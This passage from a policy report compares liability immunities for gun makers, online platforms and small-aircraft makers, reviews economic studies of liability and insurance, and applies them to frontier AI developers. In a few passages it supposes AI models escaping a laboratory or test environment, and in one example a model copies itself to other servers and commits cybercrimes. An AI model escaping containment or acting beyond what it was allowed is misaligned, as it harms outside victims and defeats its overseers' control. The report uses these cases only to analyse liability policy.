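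- act against dealers that sold a disproportionate share of the guns used in crimes
- accept a five-member oversight commission on which it had one seat

In return, 11 cities and counties immediately promised to drop their suits against the company. HUD's *Cuomo and Street Announce Philadelphia Joins Communities Dropping Lawsuits* (2000) reports that 17 local governments had done so by June and that Philadelphia was about to join them. HUD also told housing authorities to give preference, when buying guns, to companies that adopted the new code.

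Lawsuits helped bring about this agreement, but the company may have conceded less than the government claimed. *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000), a press release from the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, points out that Smith & Wesson soon described most of the terms as practices it already followed.

### Why customers and rivals turned on the company

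The National Rifle Association called the deal "a futile act of craven self-interest" in NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), and gun owners boycotted the company. Its sales fell by roughly half, according to a company spokesman quoted in Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*. Shultz lost his job within months. In May 2001, its British owner sold the company for $15 million, having paid $112.5 million for it in 1987.

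The boycott was one reason for the low price. The buyer also took on the remaining lawsuits, and ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported that handgun sales were falling nationwide.

Customers had reason to punish Smith & Wesson because the agreement restricted how they could buy guns, and many of them regarded it as gun control that Congress had not passed. They could easily buy another brand, and the NRA could organize them. About 22,000 retailers stocked the company's guns, according to Hausman, a trade journalist. The NRA warned these dealers that the new rules would apply to every gun in the shop. Smith & Wesson replied that the rules covered only its own products, but dealers could avoid the question by no longer selling them.

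Rival manufacturers had a different reason. The government had announced that any other company wanting a settlement would have to meet all of Smith & Wesson's terms. The rivals also had a good chance of getting legal protection without accepting any terms. By 2000, thirteen states had barred cities from suing gun makers, including Texas, whose governor, George W. Bush, was running for president. Andrew Cuomo, who led HUD, wrote in a memoir that the other manufacturers stopped negotiating because they could wait for the election, and a Bush victory would bring them immunity. Cuomo had an interest in blaming the election, but the rivals' decision fits the earlier theory that companies reject safety terms when their chance of immunity is good enough.

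Smith & Wesson also got less protection than it needed. Only about half of the 32 local governments suing it had dropped out by June 2000, and a city could give up its own claims but not those of people who had been shot. The company suffered the full political damage of settling and was still a defendant. The Bush administration later abandoned the agreement, and nobody ever enforced it.

### The 2005 firearms law

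In 2005, Congress protected the whole gun industry with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most lawsuits against makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with guns that worked as designed. Congressional Digest's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) notes that the law also applied to suits already in court.

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act has six exceptions. Victims can still sue, for example, over injuries caused by a defective gun or by a company's knowing violation of a gun sales law. In 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson and a distributor did not fit the exception for knowing violations, because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies helped traffickers who supplied its drug cartels.

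Earlier versions of the bill would have let victims sue if a company's recklessness or gross negligence caused death or injury, but Congress left that out of the final text. It did require dealers to supply a lock or storage device with each handgun they sell to the public. The act does not include Smith & Wesson's other main concessions, such as smart guns and the oversight commission.

Supporters of legal protection for gun companies argued that a single successful lawsuit could destroy the industry. Senator Jack Reed, an opponent, answered that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved gun companies. His reply was weak because one suit by a large city could cost far more than an ordinary injury claim. But the risk of bankruptcy was a stronger reason to limit damages than to protect grossly negligent companies.

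### Prodigy and Section 230

Online platforms won their protection much faster. Prodigy, an early online service, advertised itself as suitable for families and removed offensive messages from its bulletin boards. In 1994, an anonymous user posted a message on one of the boards accusing the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for libel, and in May 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, like a newspaper, was legally responsible for the message because it exercised editorial control.

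Four years earlier, a federal court had ruled in favor of CompuServe, a competitor that did not review the content it carried. The two rulings suggested that a platform could reduce its liability by not moderating at all. An AI developer has a similar problem if plaintiffs can use its safety research as evidence against it.

Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed a remedy within weeks. The House adopted it 420 to 4 in August 1995, and it became law as Section 230 in February 1996, less than nine months after the ruling. Online companies and civil liberties groups supported it.

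Section 230 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and it protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith. The first protection applies whether or not a platform moderates, although Congress could have solved Prodigy's problem with a safe harbor only for platforms that moderated responsibly.

In 1997, a federal appeals court extended the protection to platforms that knew about harmful posts. An anonymous user of America Online had falsely linked Kenneth Zeran to T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received death threats and complained to the company repeatedly, but the court held that he could not sue it for being slow to act. It reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, platforms would delete anything anyone complained about.

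Congress passed Section 230 along with criminal penalties for making indecent material available to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down most of those penalties in 1997 because they violated free speech. Section 230 remained in force, so platforms kept their protection without the main duty that had come with it.

### The 1994 law on small aircraft

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994. *General Aviation*, a 2001 report by Congress's audit office (GAO), attributes the decline partly to lawsuits. The industry's yearly spending on claims and legal defense rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, and the largest makers estimated the cost at $70,000 to $100,000 per new plane. The report also cites recessions, a large supply of cheap used planes, the loss of a tax credit and declining interest in flying.

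Small planes can stay in use for decades, and their makers could be sued over any plane they had ever built. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) cites a study by the manufacturer Beech of 203 crashes over four years. Federal investigators blamed none of the crashes on a design or manufacturing defect, yet Beech spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986, and Piper went bankrupt in 1991.

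The first bill to limit the manufacturers' liability appeared in 1986 and covered many of the industry's complaints. It failed in three successive Congresses. The manufacturers then reduced their request to a three-page bill setting a time limit on lawsuits. According to a former Senate aide in AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024), a collection of supporters' memories, they first asked for 12 years and later for 15. Senator Howard Metzenbaum, a fierce opponent, wanted 18. When they objected, he replied that 18 was already a concession from no limit at all.

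The industry had allies in the machinists' union and the main pilots' association. The union wanted the factory jobs back, and its support made it easier for Democrats to vote against the trial lawyers. In testimony that Rodriguez cites, the pilots' association reported that 92% of pilots supported the bill, although pilots were among the people who would lose the right to sue. In the House, the bill's sponsor collected 216 of the 218 signatures needed to force it out of a hostile committee, and the chairman gave way. The Senate passed its version 91 to 8.

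The U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* ends a manufacturer's liability for accidents involving aircraft more than 18 years old. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not flying scheduled services. A replacement part starts its own 18-year period. The Act does not protect a manufacturer that hid relevant safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration if this contributed to the accident. People on the ground and patients on emergency medical flights can still sue because, unlike the pilots, they had not agreed to give up their rights.

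The act added no safety duties, but aircraft manufacturers already had many. The FAA approves each design and production process, requires yearly inspections, and can ground a whole model. Congress relied on this oversight when it assumed that a serious defect would come to light within 18 years. But that assumption can fail. Rodriguez describes how Beech denied for more than 25 years that the tail of its V-tail Bonanza was dangerous. Rodriguez thinks victims could still have sued under the act's exception for hidden information.

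### Accidents after the law

Aircraft manufacturing recovered after the 1994 law. Cessna reopened its production lines, and aircraft shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, although a strong economy helped and prices kept rising. Accidents had been falling since the early 1980s, so a further fall after 1994 would not by itself show that the law made flying safer.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) uses the 18-year limit to isolate the law's effect. It follows a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and compares the change in accident risk after 1994 for planes over 18 years old with the change for younger planes. It controls for each plane's model, age, year of manufacture and use, and for changes that affected all planes in a given year.

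The accident risk for planes that lost liability coverage fell by about 11%, from roughly 7.4 accidents a year per 1,000 planes to 6.6. Other versions of the calculation give falls of 10% to 19%. A second test, which uses only the years after the law, when more planes turned 18 each year, finds a fall of about 12%. When Helland and Tabarrok treat the law as if it had passed in 1987, the effect disappears. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 suggests a 15% fall, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

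Helland and Tabarrok's explanation is moral hazard among pilots and owners, who bore more of the cost of an accident once they could not sue the manufacturer. Owners retired some old planes, and night flying in the affected planes, already uncommon, fell by about two-thirds. To study pilots' habits, Helland and Tabarrok look at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, because careful and careless pilots should be about equally likely to have them. After the law, pilots of exempt planes in this group were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, and their planes were more likely to have been inspected recently.

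It is less clear how many lives this saved. Helland and Tabarrok estimate 58 fewer deaths a year, but that assumes fatal accidents fell as fast as all accidents. When they separate accidents by severity, they find a decline only in minor accidents, and it is so large that they doubt it. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's summary of the version published in 2012, gives a larger overall decline of 13.6% and reports that major accidents without mechanical failure also fell.

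The study is a good test of pilots' behavior, but it cannot show whether manufacturers design new products less carefully when they face less liability, because they had designed these planes at least 18 years earlier. The law probably did little harm to new designs, since makers remain liable for the first 18 years. Later accidents would have had a limited influence on designs anyway, because at 7% interest, a dollar of damages due in 18 years costs a company only about 30 cents today.

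Liability may have made flying more dangerous by discouraging people from replacing old planes. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. They attribute the aging to a 90% fall in sales caused by liability costs. That explanation is probably too simple, because the slump had other causes as well.

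### When someone else can prevent the harm more cheaply

The best argument for these immunities is that the protected companies were often not the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Economists call that party the least-cost avoider, and many would place liability on it. If a pilot can avoid a crash by checking the weather, making the aircraft manufacturer pay adds legal costs and may leave the pilot less careful.

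The argument for protecting manufacturers from liability is strong for old aircraft. Pilot error causes more than two-thirds of accidents in small planes, and a congressional report that Rodriguez cites attributes only 1% to design or manufacturing defects. By the time a plane is 18 years old, its owner and mechanics control its condition.

The case for legal protection is weaker for gun makers. Criminals could most easily prevent gun crimes, but they rarely pay damages, and the threat of a lawsuit will not deter many of them. Manufacturers could reduce the supply of guns to criminals fairly cheaply by refusing to deal with a small number of shops. HUD estimated that 1.2% of dealers sold 57% of the guns used in crimes. The 2005 law removed much of the manufacturers' financial reason to cut off those dealers.

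The case for protecting platforms from liability for their users' messages depends on what the company knows. No platform can cheaply check every message before it appears, but it can often remove one after a victim complains. A narrower law could have protected platforms only until they received a credible complaint, although some people would have used false complaints to silence others.

The same reasoning would justify protecting AI developers from some claims but not others. A doctor who uses an AI model may be best placed to catch its mistakes about a patient. But if a model escapes from a laboratory, only the developer could have contained it, and the victims could have done almost nothing. A criminal's misuse of a released model falls between these cases, because the developer can sometimes block dangerous requests easily but cannot foresee every harmful use.

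### Which advantages AI developers share

| Industry | Main allies | Public argument | Time to federal protection | New safety duties in the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | Gun owners | Gun rights and the industry's survival | About 7 years from the first city suits | A lock or storage device with each handgun |
| Online platforms | Civil liberties groups | Free speech, innovation and voluntary moderation | Less than 9 months from the Prodigy ruling | None in Section 230 itself |
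| Small aircraft | Pilots and the machinists' union | Jobs and better planes | About 8 years from the first bill | None, but FAA rules continued |

Only online platforms won protection from Congress quickly. Aircraft makers needed eight years and had to ask for much less, and gun makers won protection in many states before they won it nationally. AI developers that want immunity may therefore face the threat of lawsuits for years, which gives legislators time to offer a safe harbor instead.

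AI developers can make a strong argument about innovation, as platforms did, and some have already asked for protection. Their jobs argument is weaker than Cessna's, because aircraft makers could say they would reopen closed factories, while many workers fear that AI will replace them. Developers also have many customers but no group like the NRA or the pilots' association whose members would vote on this one issue. Businesses that build products on AI models might fill that role if they thought lawsuits would make the models worse or more expensive.

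The aircraft law is a poor precedent for broad immunity from claims over AI catastrophes. Pilots agreed to give up their own claims, Congress preserved the claims of strangers on the ground, and a federal agency already closely regulated the planes. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the developer, and the United States has no comparable system for approving frontier models.

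Smith & Wesson's experience suggests that a developer could lose customers if it accepts safety rules when its competitors don't, but the risk depends on the rules. Customers would hardly notice stronger containment or outside audits of a laboratory, but they could switch to a competitor over identity checks or a model that refused more of their requests. A developer therefore has more reason to want rules of the kind customers notice to bind the whole industry before it accepts them itself.

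## Statistical studies of firms with more or less of their own money at stake

The history of an industry rarely shows how much liability changed its behavior, because laws, markets and technology were changing at the same time. Economists have been better able to isolate the effect by studying cases where a court or legislature changed how much some companies stood to lose but not others like them. Most of these studies concern pollution, oil wells and fuel tanks. They support the theory that companies take less care when other people would bear part of the loss, and they roughly estimate the size of the effect. They provide much less evidence on whether liability makes companies want regulation.

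### Moving dangerous work to companies that cannot pay

A company can limit what it stands to lose by leaving dangerous work to a smaller one. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this practice for hazards that make workers ill many years later. By the time the workers sue, a small employer may have spent its money or closed. A large manufacturer therefore has a reason to contract out the hazardous part of its production to a small supplier.

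Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to a substantial change in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggest that large companies were shedding risky work. This evidence is indirect, because small companies may have entered for other reasons, such as cheaper labor, and a count of new companies cannot show whether the work became more dangerous.

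When an oil well stops producing, its owner has to plug it so that it does not contaminate groundwater or leak methane. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the typical cost at $20,000 to $180,000 per well. An owner can avoid that cost by selling the well before it has to be plugged. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) find that wells with low revenue are sold especially often and tend to go to companies with low revenue. The wells produce about as much in later years as similar wells that were not sold, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. Some sales may happen because the buyer can run old wells more cheaply, not because the seller wants to escape liability, but lower running costs would not explain why the new owners leave more wells unplugged.

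### A ruling that protected parent companies

The most convincing study of companies escaping liability is about toxic waste. Superfund, a 1980 American law, makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay for cleanup, which costs an average of $43 million for sites on the government's priority list. Many polluters are subsidiaries of larger companies, and if a subsidiary goes bankrupt, the government wants its parent to pay.

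During the 1990s, regional federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution. In some regions, including California's, a parent could be liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. In others, including Texas's, a parent was usually liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In June 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent had to pay only if it had abused the corporate form or had operated the polluting plant itself. The ruling gave parents new protection in about half the country and changed little in the other half.

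*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses this chance geographic difference. Suppose a chemical company has one plant in California and another in Texas, and both use the same solvent. After the ruling, the California plant puts 2% more of the solvent into the ground and the Texas plant puts in 5% less. The California figure alone is weak evidence of the ruling's effect, because the company's finances, the solvent's price and the national economy may also have changed. But those changes would have affected the Texas plant as well. Subtracting the Texas change from the California change removes them and leaves 7 percentage points, the estimated effect of the ruling. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

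The real study does this for 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, comparing plants that have the same parent and plants that use the same chemical. The method would still go wrong if something else had increased pollution in California's half of the country after 1998. Akey and Appel check for that in several ways:

- Before the ruling, pollution in the two halves followed similar trends.
- Plants with no parent company, which the ruling could not affect, did not pollute more afterwards.
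- Air and water pollution showed no clear change. Superfund cleanups concentrate on the ground, so a general loosening of standards would probably have shown up in all three.
- The result holds when they leave out any one court's region, and when they use only states along the border between the two halves.

It is hard to think of another explanation that would start in 1998, affect only ground pollution at plants with parent companies, and follow the boundaries between court jurisdictions.

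Ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% in the five years after the ruling, and by about 17% at plants whose parents had publicly traded shares. The plants did not produce more or hire more people. They became 15% to 17% less likely to cut pollution by changing their production processes, for example by modifying equipment. The increase in pollution came from subsidiaries with weaker credit, as the theory predicts, because a parent's liability only matters when the subsidiary cannot pay. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives gained most from swings in the share price, although these groups of companies differ in other ways.

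The effect of 5% to 9% is modest, but the law changed only in a limited way. A parent could still lose everything it had invested in the subsidiary, and federal rules on waste disposal at working plants stayed in force. The estimate therefore reflects the removal of only part of the liability while regulation continued, and removing all liability would presumably have a larger effect. The exact percentage is uncertain because nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution and the plants report their own figures.

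AI developers could benefit from the same protection, since American corporate law normally shields a parent company from its subsidiary's debts. A legislature that wants the parent to worry about a subsidiary's models would have to make the parent liable by statute.

### Drillers who had to post a bond

Texas made the opposite change, requiring companies to put more money at stake. In the late 1990s, two-fifths of its oil and gas producers had revenue of less than about $86,000 a year. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) roughly estimates in its online appendix that a single abandoned well does about $120,000 in damage, mostly by putting groundwater at risk. A small producer could go bankrupt and leave the well to the state.

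A 2001 law required every producer to guarantee that it would clean up. Most did so with a bond, under which a financial company promises to pay if the producer does not. McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III* puts the amount at $25,000 for a company with one to ten wells. The issuer has its own money at risk, so it checks each producer's finances and safety record before setting a price. A producer with a bad record might have to pay a lot or be unable to find an issuer.

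The state enforced the rule when each company next renewed its yearly license, between March 2002 and February 2003. Officials had assigned the renewal months and companies could not change them, so for much of that year some companies had bonds while similar companies did not yet need them. Boomhower finds that output among the smallest 80% of companies fell by about 5% when they became subject to the rule. License renewals in the surrounding years had no measurable effect on output, so the renewal process itself did not cause the drop.

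Many small companies left the business. The table covers companies that were already producing before 1997, divided into five groups by size.

| Size of producer | Share leaving in the year before the rule | Share leaving in the year the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
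| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The largest companies hardly reacted. They could already pay for most of the damage they might do, so a bond added little to what they stood to lose.

Companies that left the industry after the rule abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 24%. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison. These effects are large for such a small bond, but they come mainly from comparing Texas before and after the law, so they are less secure than the results based on renewal months. Boomhower looked for other changes in the state's oil and gas rules at the time and found mostly procedural ones.

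Some of the improvement came from companies leaving the market rather than taking more care. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, reports that the small producers with the worst environmental records left, while violations by large producers barely changed. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. That shift is good for Texas groundwater, but it doesn't show how much more careful any one company became. The rule probably also drove out some careful small companies, because a bond costs more than the damage it covers once the issuer charges fees, and the issuer may demand cash up front.

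The bonds paid for only a sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021), which supports journalism. *Managing Environmental Liability* finds that bonds fall short of the average cost of plugging an abandoned well in 11 of the 13 states it examines. So a financial requirement can change an industry even when it is much too small to compensate the victims, perhaps because somebody with money at risk has to approve each company first.

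### Two ways to insure a fuel tank

Requiring companies to carry coverage may do little for safety if careless companies pay the same price as careful ones. American gas stations provide a test. Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for leaks, by buying private insurance or joining a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each created a fund that charged owners the same small fee whether their tanks were rusting steel or new fiberglass, and paid most of its costs from a tax on fuel.

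By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the Michigan and Illinois funds. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

Private insurers charged higher premiums for riskier tanks. In 2004, one company's base premiums ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Double walls added $2,600 to $3,000 to the price of a tank but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value, so even owners who didn't care about groundwater had good reason to choose them.

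Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, follow about 236,000 tanks in the three states over 14 years. After the switch, the share of tanks that leaked in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to the two states that kept their funds. Yin and colleagues estimate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs, because owners closed or replaced old tanks before they failed.

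Comparisons between insured companies are often misleading because careful companies may choose different insurance from careless ones. That is unlikely here, since almost every owner used the cheap state fund while it existed, and every owner in Michigan lost it when the state closed it. A more serious worry is that privately insured owners hid leaks to keep their premiums down. The study argues against this because owners have to test the ground when they remove a tank and face fines of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak. But only one state made the switch, so some other change in Michigan could account for part of the result.

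Owners were financially responsible for leaks under both systems, but the flat fee removed much of their incentive to prevent leaks. The state funds were supposed to require owners to meet federal technical standards, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told the researchers that states did not always enforce this requirement. Refusing to pay would have left the pollution in the ground. A public fund for victims of AI accidents would face similar pressure to pay out even if the developer had broken the fund's safety conditions.

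### What liability does to research

Liability can also affect which products companies try to invent. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that higher product liability costs were associated with more research up to a point and less research beyond it. Moderate liability gives a company a reason to design a safer product, while very high liability can make the product not worth developing.

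In later work, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that innovation in medical implants fell after lawsuits in the early 1990s sharply increased the risk for companies that supplied the plastics used in implants. The suppliers' own patenting did not change much. Galasso and Luo also found that manufacturers of CT scanners developed more technology for reducing radiation doses after news in 2009 that scanners had given some patients too much. The scanner case is weaker evidence about liability, because worried patients and hospitals also wanted safer machines.

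The implant case matters for AI because innovation fell at companies further down the supply chain. A frontier developer that feared lawsuits over medical advice could refuse to supply its model to medical software companies, even if their products would have done more good than harm.

### From common accidents to rare disasters

All of these studies depend on harm that is frequent enough to measure. A 20% fall is easy to detect in a state with thousands of leaks. Suppose that five AI developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Together they would cause one about every 20 years. If stronger liability cut the risk by 20%, they would cause one about every 25 years, and nobody could detect the difference in the records.

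Researchers could instead count smaller events, such as models escaping from test environments, but as with Weil's punitive damages, fewer small accidents would not necessarily mean less danger of a catastrophe. Texas blowouts are the closest these studies come to rare and serious accidents, and they are still much more common and much less destructive than the AI disasters people worry about.

The companies also differ. For most accidents, a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars resembles the largest Texas producers more than a gas station or a small driller. It can already pay for the damage, so requiring it to carry insurance should change its behavior very little. For a disaster that would cost trillions, the same developer is in the small driller's position, and the Texas results suggest that the amount it has at stake could matter a great deal. But a small driller could at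 least buy a bond for part of the damage, and many that could not afford one left the business. Legislators might be unwilling to let a leading AI developer close because it could not get insurance.

In one respect, the pollution studies are closer to the AI case than Helland and Tabarrok's aviation study, because people living above polluted groundwater, unlike pilots, can do little to prevent the accident.

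### No test of political support

None of these studies tests whether liability leads companies to support safety rules. They count pounds of waste, leaks, violations, inventions, and companies entering or leaving a business, but not lobbying or testimony to legislators. Akey and Appel cite earlier research that associates strict liability with fewer environmental accidents and better compliance with regulations, but a company can comply with a rule it opposes. The closest evidence is Fishback and Kantor's work on workers' compensation, which connects liability to the laws that states passed, not to the positions of particular employers.

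Some evidence fits the rival outcome, in which exposed companies seek relief from liability. Investors valued the protection that parent companies won in *Bestfoods*. In the days after the Supreme Court heard arguments in March 1998, companies with more of their plants in the affected regions gained roughly 1% in share value relative to the others. The decision itself moved prices very little, perhaps because investors had already inferred the result from the justices' questions. Companies that become more valuable when their liability shrinks have a reason to ask legislators to reduce it further.

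When the federal government first required tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks, gas stations and other small-business advocates protested that private insurance was expensive and hard to find. Many states responded by creating the subsidized funds, which moved much of the cost to people who bought fuel. Yin and colleagues mention this history as background and do not test it. Owners of small gas stations also had better grounds for complaint than a rich AI developer would.

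Researchers could test the political claim with the methods they have used for pollution. *Bestfoods* reduced liability more for some companies than for others, so a study could compare how the two groups lobbied on waste regulation before and after 1998. If liability gives companies a reason to favor safety rules, the companies that gained the most protection should have become less supportive of waste regulation, relative to the rest.

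## Whether insurers can cover AI catastrophes and make developers safer

Michigan's fuel tanks leaked less after their owners had to buy insurance priced by risk. Some researchers hope insurers could have a similar effect on frontier AI developers, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. But insurance also pays part of the cost of a developer's carelessness, and no insurer could pay for the worst AI disasters.

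### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer can make a company safer in several ways. It can charge risky companies more, leave them to pay the first part of any loss, inspect them, or require certain precautions before offering cover. It can also refuse to insure a company, or reject a claim if the company broke the policy's terms. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims.

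These efforts have to outweigh moral hazard. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident for which it would be liable. A precaution costing $60 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $100 million of expected harm each year. The table shows how much the developer itself would save each year by taking the precaution, before subtracting the precaution's cost.

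| Insurance | Developer worth $50 billion | Developer worth $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $20 million |
| Full cover at a flat premium | $0 | $0 |
| Full cover at a premium that tracks the risk | $100 million | $100 million |

With a flat premium, neither developer would take the precaution, so insurance makes the richer one less careful than it was without insurance. With a premium that tracks the risk, both would take it. The poorer developer becomes safer than it was without insurance, because its premium reflects harm it could never have paid for. The richer developer is only as safe as it was before, so an insurer has to do more than set a fair price to make a company like that safer.

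### Car crashes and data breaches

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers often do a regulator's work. They estimate how likely different harms are, decide which precautions are worth requiring, and investigate claims much as a court would. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers often regulate badly. Insurers compete for customers, so they may charge too little for a risk, and they often fail to coordinate with one another. Some have encouraged companies to avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information, which reduces claims without reducing accidents.

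Car insurance is one of the successes that Trout describes. Insurers representing 80% of the American market jointly funded a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash and develops better safety technology. Insurers were well placed to do this because they can gain from safety features that do little for the car's buyer. For example, a buyer gains little from headlights that don't dazzle oncoming drivers, but an insurer that covers both drivers saves money when they don't collide. Drivers also have reason to trust the ratings, since insurers don't sell cars. But Trout regards this kind of cooperation among insurers as the exception.

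Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, has been a disappointment. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, a scholar of cybersecurity policy, treated it as a warning for AI in a 2025 paper on the limits of liability and insurance. In earlier work with Daniel Woods, they found that lawyers often take charge of the technical investigation after a breach. To keep the findings out of court, the lawyers may tell investigators not to write a full report or recommend improvements. This protects the company in a lawsuit, but the company and its insurer learn less about how to prevent the next breach.

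In the 2010s, several insurers also discovered that they had unknowingly exposed themselves to hacking losses through their ordinary business policies.

For insurers, frontier AI is more like hacking than car crashes. Car insurers see many similar accidents every year, so they can learn which precautions work. Frontier models change within months and have caused few serious accidents, and their developers already worry about creating evidence for plaintiffs. Trout suggests that no-fault liability would ease that worry, because a company that pays regardless of fault has less to gain from legal maneuvers. But the company would still have a reason to hide evidence that its model caused the harm.

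### Where insurance might do the most good

Trout works for an AI insurance company, so his conclusions deserve some caution, but his framework is useful. He first asks what would make an industry take too little care even if it were liable for accidents, then whether insurers have the means and motive to correct that.

On this basis, Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders. In one of his examples, which closely resembles the worm case, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. The victims never bought anything from the developer, so they cannot punish it by switching to a competitor. Such an accident is also rare enough that the managers who neglected the risk will probably have left before it happens. A yearly premium charges some of that future cost to their own budgets.

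Ordinary product failures are different because customers notice them. If a chatbot often invents facts, businesses will hesitate to use it for important work, and the developer that fixes the problem first will win sales. Developers therefore have a strong reason to fix it even without insurers. An insurer can still help by certifying a product, since customers may trust an insurer that would have to pay if the product failed. But Trout finds much less room for improvement here than with catastrophes.

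The distinction is less clear than it sounds. If a developer's coding model introduced a fault into software that hospitals and banks depend on, the damage would be catastrophic, even though it began with a customer using a product. Trout classes this as a product accident, but many of the victims would be the customers' own clients and patients, who had no more choice of model than the victims of an escaped model.

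### Why commercial cover may stop near $20 billion

The largest policies for property damage and liability, such as those for airlines and nuclear plants, are worth a few billion dollars. Some companies combine several policies, but Trout doubts that any company's total exceeds $20 billion. Weil estimates that the largest liability policies are worth $10 billion. Both figures are much smaller than the damage from the disasters that worry people most.

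American insurers of homes, cars and businesses together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus, the money beyond what they expect to owe. That surplus backs policies that Trout estimates at $30 trillion to $45 trillion. A $1 trillion AI disaster would leave almost none of the surplus for an unusually bad year of storms and fires.

Even $20 billion of cover would be expensive. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer that covered a single developer with a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion claim would have an expected payout of $200 million a year, but it would have to keep about $20 billion available. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium would be about $1.2 billion, six times the expected payout.

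A large insurer can charge less because the same capital also supports thousands of unrelated policies. Sharing capital this way works poorly for a group of frontier developers because their models might all have the same weakness.

Most existing policies would pay little or nothing toward an AI catastrophe. Trout says they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any one event, so if a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits against a company with a limit of $5 million per claim, the insurer pays $5 million in total.

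### Can a developer pay $20 billion?

In 2024, Trout treated the judgment-proof problem as a main reason for compulsory insurance. The 2025 article ranks it lower among the reasons, which Trout calls surprising. Trout considers whether a developer could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Trout thought many startups could not and was unsure about the two largest, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, with revenue of about $2 billion a year, and OpenAI was worth $300 billion but losing billions.

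Those figures are now far out of date. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in late May 2026 and OpenAI at $852 billion in March, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026).

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for selling its shares to the public, on October 26. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. Its reported loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year was mostly an accounting effect, because the rising value of its shares increased the stated cost of notes that investors could exchange for them. The business itself brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

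A $20 billion judgment would therefore take about 15% of Anthropic's cash. Paying it might be harder than that suggests, because the company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. If a disaster drove its customers away, victims might have to compete with suppliers for its remaining money.

The new figures strengthen Trout's conclusion for a $20 billion accident. But $20 billion is the amount insurers could pay, and a disaster could cost far more. Anthropic could not pay for $1 trillion of damage, particularly since a disaster on that scale would destroy much of its market value. The judgment-proof problem is still serious for the largest catastrophes, and insurance can do little about it.

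### Racing and overconfidence

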